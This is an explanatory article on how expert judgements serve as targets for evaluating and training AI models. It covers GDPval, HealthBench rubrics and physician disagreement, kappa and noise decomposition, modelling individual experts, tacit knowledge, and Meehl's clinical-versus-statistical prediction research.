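GDPval used ratings to check the quality of its tasks. The 220 published tasks averaged 4.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, and three-quarters scored about 4.3 or higher. High scores are expected after several rounds of review, but with most of them so close together, they can hardly distinguish good tasks from excellent ones. Researchers can subtract each rater's average from their scores to correct for a general tendency to be strict or lenient, but this doesn't resolve differences in what raters value, such as when one rewards brevity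 and another rewards detail.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with creative work, which has no answer key. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the *consensual assessment technique*, under which a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In some of her studies, artists rated collages that children had made from the same materials.

The technique requires judges who know the field and work alone. They receive no definition of creativity and no training toward a common standard. Each sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against the best work in the field. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they distinguish creativity from skill. The researcher then measures how closely the judges agree and averages their ratings only if agreement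 is high.

The rule against training matters because agreement between untrained judges is evidence that the field has a shared standard. Trained judges may agree partly because they have learned the same instructions. GDPval trained its experts, which makes sense for a benchmark that needs consistent grades but makes the 71% harder to interpret. One limit of Amabile's method is that its ratings are relative to the set, so the best collage in a weak group can score as high as the best in a strong one.

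### Accept or reject

Another option is to show an expert one piece of work and ask for a yes or no on whether it is good enough to use, as METR did with its maintainers. Many professionals already make such decisions. Editors accept articles and maintainers merge patches, so an organisation may already have thousands of verdicts. But these decisions also depend on things other than quality. A maintainer may turn down a well-written feature because the project doesn't need it.

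A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish work that narrowly fails from work that fails badly. It also depends on each expert's standard for acceptance, so two experts who rank ten letters identically may accept different numbers of them. METR recovered some of this detail by also asking how close each patch was to being mergeable.

A win rate based on comparisons counts every loss the same, so it doesn't show how bad the losing work was or whether another expert would agree that it lost. In a follow-up to GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. In just under half of the ratings, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. In about 29%, the expert found it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which it was rated catastrophic, a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis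 or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the expert thought the model's version was better.

### Edits and written reasons

When an expert corrects a draft, the original and the corrected version form a pair. The expert presumably prefers the corrected version, so the pair works as a comparison, and it also shows exactly where the faults were. Collecting the pair costs little if the expert would have corrected the draft anyway. If researchers have to commission the correction, it can cost far more than a verdict alone, because the expert has to repair the draft as well as judge it.

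Edits are hard to interpret. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how serious a fault was, since correcting a wrong deadline in a letter may change only one word. A busy expert may correct the worst sentences and leave others that are tolerable, so an unchanged sentence is not necessarily a good one. If a draft takes the wrong approach, the expert may discard it and start again, so a collection of edits can lack the worst drafts, which developers most need to know about.

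Written reasons can explain a verdict that would otherwise be only a tick or a number. In the 2026 ICLR version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that they read the graders' explanations and found that most concerned instructions, factual accuracy or formatting. They then used a language model to sort all the explanations into these groups and into narrower types of fault. The table shows some of the results as a percentage of all the work each model produced.

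| Fault the expert gave as a reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Left out required content | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Broken formatting | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The formatting figures fit GPT-5's reputation for weaker presentation, but its advantage in accuracy looks small, and it left out required content more often than Claude did. These figures do not clearly support the claim in the conference version that GPT-5 excelled at following instructions.

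These percentages count only the faults that experts noticed and considered worth writing down, so none of them is a true error rate. An expert will see a broken table immediately but may take a long time to find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Because some of their knowledge is tacit, experts may also give the reason that is easiest to state rather than the one that decided their judgement.

### Criteria written in advance

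With a rubric, experts do much of their work before grading begins. Writing the criteria takes a long time, but the same list can be used to grade any number of answers. GDPval's human graders, by contrast, have to do a new round of grading for every new model.

The main example is HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench. They listed situations for the benchmark to cover, and a language model used these to generate most of the 5,000 conversations. Other conversations started from search queries or from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers. HealthBench's developers filtered the conversations for realism and consistency before the physicians wrote criteria for each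 one.

The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares the dataset with its own benchmark. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the answer follows the user's instructions. The physicians gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. For example, if a user has chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 points for a question about current medicines and −8 for a false reassurance. The weights are also judgements, and because different physicians wrote the criteria for different conversations, one physician's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

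To rely less on individual views, HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply to many conversations. They concern critical behaviour, such as sending a user to emergency care when necessary. The developers wrote them with the physicians' help and attached one to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it applied. These criteria cover 3,671 of the conversations but leave out much of the detail in the individual lists.

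HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. To check these decisions, the developers had physicians grade answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 such judgements by 186 of the physicians, usually two per case, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, even though physicians had approved the criteria.

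Experts also have to decide how to combine the criteria into a score. HealthBench adds up points, so points earned elsewhere can offset an omission. *ClinConsensus*, which covers 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. Its physicians helped set the threshold at 10. A total can be useful for comparing models, while a threshold is closer to deciding whether an answer is good enough to use.

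A rubric omits whatever its writers did not think of. A lawyer writing a rubric for a letter might list the correct deadline and court but forget to say that the letter must not sound as if the firm has given up on the case. The same lawyer would notice that tone immediately when comparing two drafts.

### The conditions of judging

The same form of judgement can give different results depending on who the experts are and how they work. GDPval required fluent English and at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and accepted about 10% of applicants. Most of its experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. HealthBench drew on physicians from many more countries, while METR used each project's own maintainers. The make-up of an expert panel can therefore build one group's habits into the training target.

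Blinding means hiding who produced each piece of work, so that an expert's opinion of AI or of a particular company does not affect the verdict. GDPval removed the models' names from the files, but the work itself could still reveal the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers left these signs in because removing them would have changed the work the experts were judging. An expert who can recognise AI writing may favour it or mark it down, and the GDPval results don't show which happened or how often.

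Time affects which faults an expert can find. GDPval's graders had 109 minutes, much longer than someone who skims two answers, but that may not be enough to check every figure in work that took a professional almost seven hours. Instructions can also direct an expert's attention to particular faults, as the citation checks in the study by Hwang and colleagues may have done.

GDPval paid contributors at least $40 an hour, with higher rates for some occupations and places, and pay did not depend on which model won. Staff monitored how long contributors took and occasionally offered bonuses for faster work, subject to quality checks. Such bonuses make judgements cheaper but can encourage experts to rely on features they can see quickly, such as layout.

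Experts may also judge work differently when they have to use or maintain it. A GDPval grader doesn't have to use the winning spreadsheet in a business, and a HealthBench physician never meets the patient. The maintainer in the LOG_WARNING case would have to maintain the code for years, and so has a reason to care about a fault that users can't yet see. A stake in the work can also make an expert cautious about unfamiliar but sound methods. Neither GDPval nor HealthBench compared experts who would use the work with experts who would not, so the size of this effect on their results is unknown.

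## How consistent experts are with each other, over time and with their own stated criteria

An expert's verdict is a good training target only if another qualified expert, or the same one a few months later, would give much the same verdict. Researchers check this by having several people judge the same work, or one person judge it twice. They can also ask experts to write down their criteria and test whether a model given those criteria scores work as the experts do.

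### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can make raters look more consistent than they are, because people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 letters and each approves 80 of them. They approve the same 70 letters and reject the same 10, so they agree on 80%. If each had approved 80 letters at random, we would still expect them to agree on 68, approving the same 64 and rejecting the same 4.

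Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the lawyers it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each had approved only 50 letters and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is, so two equally careful pairs of raters can get very different values if one pair receives mostly good work.

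HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and decided 77% of the time that an answer met the criterion. At that rate, chance would give about 65% agreement, so their kappa is a little under 0.4. Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement among GDPval's graders, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.34 to 0.42, depending on whether ties count as a possible verdict.

Agreement is much higher when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, filtered its criteria to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. Pairs of human raters then agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with the 57.6% expected by chance. That is nearly as reliable as a software test, but such criteria leave out much of what people consult experts for.

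The same experts can also agree well on one quality and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies by language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. With only 60 replies, the true value for endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a computing education study in which 28 graders used the same rubric. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when they re-marked their own batch.

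### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kappa shows how much raters disagree but not why. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, distinguishes three sources of unwanted variation between judgements. Suppose two lawyers each give the same three letters a score out of 10.

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
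| Lawyer B | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Lawyer A is two points more generous on average. This general difference in strictness is *level noise*. After subtracting it, A is still one point higher on the first letter and three points higher on the second, but four points lower on the third. These remaining differences are *pattern noise*, which arises because the lawyers react differently to particular letters. Perhaps B dislikes the aggressive tone of the second. If A read the first letter again next week and gave it 8, the change would be *occasion noise*, which comes from mood, tiredness or anything else that differed that day. Some of the apparent pattern noise in the table may be occasion noise, and the lawyers would have to score the letters again to show how much.

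Statisticians measure these sources by splitting up the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = real differences between the letters + level noise + pattern noise + occasion noise

Each part can then be stated as a percentage of the total. These percentages depend on the work being rated as well as on the raters. The same lawyers would look less reliable when rating ten similar letters than ten very different ones, because the real differences between the letters would be smaller.

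Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. A 1981 study, which UChicago News discussed with Sunstein, gave about 200 judges the same 16 hypothetical cases, and they all agreed on prison in only three.

Differences in how strict experts are are the easiest to notice. Medical educators call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* reports that this difference alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25 in a British clinical examination. Sibony and Sunstein think that pattern noise, which is variation in how different people judge particular cases, is often larger than differences in strictness. They attribute it to people's values, preferences and tastes, so some of what they call noise may be an expert's considered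 view.

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, provides some evidence that evaluators hold consistent views of their own. They judged AI answers with three scoring methods, including a checklist and a rubric. Each evaluator's results were more consistent across the methods than different evaluators' results were with each other. Random slips are therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences between evaluators, though this doesn't show whether the evaluators would have held the same views months later.

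Experts change their verdicts over time, sometimes a great deal. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of doctors' decisions. In one study, surgeons judged 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed.

In pathology, consistency depends heavily on the diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated their own verdict 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. Since they agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other, much of their disagreement probably came from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

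Experts repeat their own judgements more consistently when the question is well defined. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course for pathologists on measuring a protein in lung tumours. When they judged whether a sample passed a 1% cut-off, they gave the same verdict on the second day in 95.9% of 4,441 repeated assessments. With a 50% cut-off, the share fell to 91.4%. Memory may have helped, since the readings were much closer together than those of the breast biopsies.

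### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas applied the same kind of analysis to the physicians' judgements from HealthBench. Each of the 29,511 cases is one answer checked against one consensus criterion. The analysis splits the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
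| Left over | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise, which reflects differences in overall strictness, so the physicians were about equally strict. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer would therefore gain almost nothing by finding and retraining a few harsh graders.

The criterion matters more, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. But it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether two physicians *disagree*, depending on the measure. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but this effect was also small.

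Medical specialty didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 specialties and found no reliable difference between any two in how often physicians disagreed. They also found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

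Disagreement was highest for answers of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by how often physicians judged that an answer met the criteria. Physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases where this rate was below 50%, compared with 1.9% where it was above 94%. The difference is partly arithmetic, since nearly unanimous approval leaves little room for disagreement. The pattern remained when they excluded each physician's own verdict from the quality measure, but it then explained only about 3% of the variation.

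The most useful finding concerns missing information. Physicians working as a group had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or an ambiguous question, so the user could resolve it by saying more. *Irreducible* uncertainty remains even with more detail from the user, because medicine has no settled answer.

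| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they don't. With reducible uncertainty, meaning that information is missing, the odds are 0.280 / 0.720, or 0.39. Without uncertainty, they are 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15. The odds are therefore about 2.5 times as high when information is missing. Real medical uncertainty makes no detectable difference.

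Physicians don't disagree more when the medicine is unsettled. This may be because they can agree that a question is open and that a good answer should admit it. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, those on expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%, and those on asking the user for more context had the highest, at 30.0%. When a user mentions a headache but not their age or how long it has lasted, one physician may want the model to ask first, and another may think general advice is enough.

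Filling such gaps is cheap compared with hiring more physicians, but it would remove only part of the disagreement. The uncertainty labels, which apply to whole conversations, explain 3.4% of the variation. Labels for each answer and criterion might explain more.

### What two graders can show

The leftover 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as pattern noise and occasion noise, is too high an estimate of that noise because their model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the answers is real, but it still ends up in the leftover share.

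Their other figures allow a rough correction. If a share p of physicians would approve a case, the variance of their verdicts on it is p(1 − p), and two physicians chosen at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within cases is therefore half the rate at which pairs disagree. That rate is about 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. About 61% of the total comes from physicians differing over the same case, including the 2.4% for strictness. Roughly 23% comes from differences between answers that are unrelated to disagreement.

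Even the corrected figure combines lasting differences of opinion between physicians with verdicts that the same physician might reverse on another day. The data cannot separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the atypia study, that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover share. But reading a biopsy is a different task from grading a chatbot's answer, and they acknowledge that only repeated grading would settle the question.

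HealthBench gives a good estimate of how common disagreement is overall, but it has too few grades per case to show which cases are contested, or much about what most physicians think of any one case. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two physician graders, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. If 80% of all physicians would approve an answer, two of them chosen at random will still disagree 32% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two of them will agree half the time, and the case will then look settled.

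### Imitating nine experts

If experts have standards of their own, a model might learn to judge as a particular expert does. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three of them researchers in language processing and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents, rating each on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, the need for the product, market size and competitive advantage.

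The experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assigned scores, and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. Lin and colleagues then adapted a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to each expert separately. They tried prompting, with or without a few of the expert's scores as examples. They also tried fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the expert's scores, and model editing, which changes selected parts of the model to insert a piece of knowledge and is meant to leave the rest alone. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

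| Expert | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | Editing with background | Change when criteria were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 |
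| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 |

Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points. Without examples, the model matched expert A a third of the time and expert C almost never, so its existing judgements were much closer to some experts' than to others'. No method reached 50% for any expert.

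The last column is surprising. Telling the model how an expert claimed to assign scores made it worse at predicting that expert's scores in seven of nine cases. When the model was also given the reasons for the example scores, it also did worse in seven of the nine than with background information alone. However, several of these changes are tiny. The drops for C and F are what one changed prediction would produce in sets of 43 and 124. Expert G's drop of 13 points is harder to dismiss, but one large drop is much weaker evidence than seven would be.

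Accuracy also varied with the quality the model had to score. Averaged over the experts and the stages of editing, it was 33% to 37% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but 9.9% for competitive advantage, 6.1% for need and 4.1% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a proposal's text contains most of the information needed to judge its technical validity, while judging novelty or need takes outside knowledge and a sense of what matters. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because estimating it also takes outside knowledge.

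Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months after first scoring them. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. If three of eight scores were unchanged, the true share of unchanged scores could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. If experts do match their own earlier scores only about 37.5% of the time, a model that matches them a third of the time is doing better than it seems.

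### Knowing more than one can tell

Lin and colleagues think the stated criteria failed to help partly because expert judgement rests on tacit knowledge. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands without knowing how to explain it. An experienced editor may likewise sense that an article will need heavy rewriting before they can point to a faulty sentence.

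Programmers met this problem when they built early expert systems, which were meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions with a large set of if-then rules. They got the rules by interviewing specialists. A doctor might state a rule, see the program apply it to a patient and realise it was wrong for a reason she had never thought to mention. Each such case required another exception. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1983 that recognised how hard this knowledge is to capture.

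Cho and colleagues tested whether more can be learned from experts' behaviour than from their explanations. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors about how they respond to children's mistakes and turned the interviews into a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, including experts' replies, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write down how the experts think. They then compared this description with the three-step procedure, using each to guide GPT-4o and to train a group of about 90 novice tutors.

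GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Replies based on the instructions it had drawn from the conversations scored higher than those based on the interview-based procedure, by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 points when the novices did. Under GPT-4o's instructions, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. In the interview-based procedure, encouragement was only one of ten strategies. Perhaps the experts encouraged children so habitually that they gave it little emphasis when they described their method.

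The experiment supports Polanyi's idea, but the scoring weakens that support. The gain came mainly from replies that seemed more caring, with no clear gain in usefulness. GPT-4o also scored the replies it wrote with its own instructions 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. If it gives higher scores to a warm style that language models tend to produce, instructions that encourage that style will score well whether or not they capture what the experts know.

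### Tacit knowledge or a weak model

A model may fail to imitate an expert because it is too weak or has seen too few examples, so its failure doesn't show that the expert's knowledge can't be put into words. Either limitation could explain the results of Lin and colleagues, who used a model that was small even when it appeared in 2024 and had few training proposals for each expert. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy for expert D from 9% to 46%, so much of the initial failure in that case came from the model and the method.

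The 4.1% for innovativeness supports the same conclusion. Random scores on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time. To do worse, the model must have kept giving scores that the experts rarely gave. That error is fairly easy to correct by shifting the scores, and it has little to do with whether novelty can be put into words.

Lin and colleagues also tested the stated criteria only through model editing, a technique developed mainly for changing facts, such as who holds an office. They did not put the criteria in the prompt, as most people would. The experts wrote their criteria after they had finished scoring, so the descriptions may partly be invented explanations, or may reflect standards that had changed in the meantime.

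In another study, written criteria did help predict experts' ratings. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, had a language model score transcripts of students' practice conversations with patients and parents, then used those scores to predict the experts' overall impression. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings when the model scored general qualities such as clarity, and 0.42 when it scored the qualities named in the experts' own rating forms, though the prompts also differed in length and number of questions. Quoting the forms' detailed descriptions of each level barely improved the predictions.

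So words can convey a useful part of what experts look for, even if experts leave some of it out. To find out how much remains tacit, researchers would need to give a strong model the full criteria and many examples, then compare its errors with how much experts' own scores change when they score the same work again. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hallmen and André did this.

### What disagreement does to a target

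Disagreement between experts limits how accurate any model can appear. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will then agree 82% of the time, and a perfect model will agree with either of them 90% of the time. The experts' mistakes also shrink the measured gap between models. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 95%, they will agree with an expert 82% and 86% of the time.

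A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it judges no better than they do. *What Users Cannot See* warns of this in its own results, because it compared models with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than either expert alone.

Disagreement between individual experts can also make the limit on a model's performance look lower than it is. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two mathematics teachers judged children's drawings and agreed on about 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.45 after partial credit for near misses. The paper suggests that a model with a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be close to the best possible. But a third teacher resolved nearly all the disagreements, and only 10 to 20 of the 150 drawings were open to reasonable dispute, so a model graded against the final verdicts could do considerably better.

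Averaging several experts' ratings raises the limit on how well a model's output can correlate with them. In one of Hallmen and André's sets of conversations, real differences between the conversations accounted for 53% of the variance in a single expert's ratings, and noise for the other 47%. A model's correlation with those ratings can reach at most about √0.53, or 0.73. Averaging four experts' ratings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, from 47 parts to about 12, while the variance from real differences stays at 53. Real differences then account for 82% of the variance, and the limit on the correlation rises to about 0.91.

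Who gives the extra verdicts matters. If L, P and O are the variances of level, pattern and occasion noise, the noise that remains around the profession's average view is

- (L + P + O) / n for n experts who each judge once
- L + P + O / n for one expert who judges n times, if the pattern noise is stable

Repeated judgements by one expert give a more precise estimate of that expert's view but don't bring it closer to other experts' views. Pairwise comparisons remove level noise (differences in how strict experts are overall) without averaging, because a strict expert and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. They would help little with HealthBench, because its physicians were already about equally strict.

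Adding more experts can't correct a mistake they all share, settle a difference in taste or supply missing information. If a question leaves out the patient's age, a hundred physicians will give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides than a few would, but including the age might have led them to agree.

Before paying for more experts, developers could ask their current ones to judge a sample of the work again some months later. If the experts contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, as the pathologists did on atypia, collecting more verdicts will give a steadier target. If they repeat their earlier verdicts but still disagree with their colleagues, developers will have to decide whether to train toward the average or toward a particular standard.

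## Whether expert approval predicts results

An expert who approves a piece of work is usually also predicting that it will turn out well. A lawyer who approves a letter contesting a dismissal expects it to help the client, and a maintainer who merges a patch expects it to cause little trouble later. Experts who agree with each other and give the same verdict months later can still be wrong about the results. Advocates of objective measures can point to decades of research in which simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experienced professionals.

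### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they predicted better in almost every study. Meehl thought clinicians paid too little attention to base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among similar people. A clinician who finds a patient's story alarming may predict violence even though few patients with that history become violent.

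Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of combining information. In the clinical method, someone thinks informally about a case, sometimes discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the conclusion. The procedure's inputs can still come from people, such as an interviewer's rating of a candidate.

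A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that the formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The formulas' average advantage was modest, at about 10% greater accuracy, but a formula also costs much less than a clinician's time.

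### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula derived only from experts' judgements can outperform those experts. He had 29 clinical psychologists judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. The 861 patients already had diagnoses based on fuller information. For each psychologist, Goldberg used regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced their judgements. In 26 of 29 cases, this formula matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did, according to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

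Suppose, for example, that a lawyer predicts how much compensation clients will win by adding two scores out of 5, one for the strength of the evidence and one for the size of the loss. Case A gets 5 and 4, or 9 in total, and case B gets 4 and 4, or 8. But she is tired when she reads A and marks it down to 7, then reads B in a good mood and marks it up to 9, so she ranks the weaker case first. Her moods are unrelated to the evidence or the loss, so a regression over several hundred cases averages them out and recovers her rule, which always puts A ahead of B.

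How much the formula gains depends on how inconsistent she is. If her moods are also unrelated to the outcome, then

correlation of her scores with the outcome = correlation of her rule with the outcome × √(share of the variance in her scores that comes from the rule)

Suppose her rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the compensation and accounts for 64% of the variance in her scores. Her own scores then have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40, with the compensation. The formula recovers the 0.50 correlation without using any case outcomes. The formula would do worse if some of what looked like her moods was knowledge. For example, she may have marked A down because its main witness had left the country, which neither score records.

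Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested whether the judges' weights mattered. They built formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome in five studies.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
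|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models always predicted better than the judges, but random weights outperformed the models in three of the five studies, and equal weights in all five. The judges' sense of how much each factor mattered therefore added little. Much of the benefit came from applying any sensible rule consistently.

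Experts were still needed to choose the factors and to know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did. If the same holds for professional work by AI, experts may be more reliable at identifying what to look for in a letter or a patch than at grading it overall.

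Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, is more cautious about models of judges. He finds that these models usually make decisions similar to those of the experts they imitate, although in three studies they improved companies' production decisions.

### When intuition deserves trust

The people who estimated the values of ellipses did far better than the judges in the other four studies. The experimenters had used a fixed formula to calculate each value from the ellipse's size, shape and shade, and participants learned the right answer after every attempt.

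Kahneman and Klein think intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They agreed on this even though they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who decide well under pressure. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

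In one of Klein's examples, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. When researchers asked about particular incidents, the nurses described signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. In this case the nurses' tacit knowledge was accurate, and a rubric based on textbooks would have missed part of it.

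The table applies the two conditions to judgements that Kahneman and Klein discuss.

| Judgement | Are there reliable signs? | When does the expert find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse suspects that a newborn has an infection | Yes | When the blood tests come back |
| A fire commander thinks a building will collapse | Yes | During the same fire |
| A forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature | Yes | The next day |
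| An auditor looks for signs of fraud | Some | Late, if at all |
| A trader thinks a share is underpriced | Almost none | Soon, but the result is mostly chance |
| An analyst predicts political events years ahead | Almost none | Years later |

The same person can be an expert in one part of a job but not another. Auditors judge hard data such as unpaid invoices better than signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both a 1992 list of professions with real expertise and a list of those without it.

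Experts' confidence does not show which of their judgements to trust. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his assessments barely predicted their results at the training school. Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid because he infected them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

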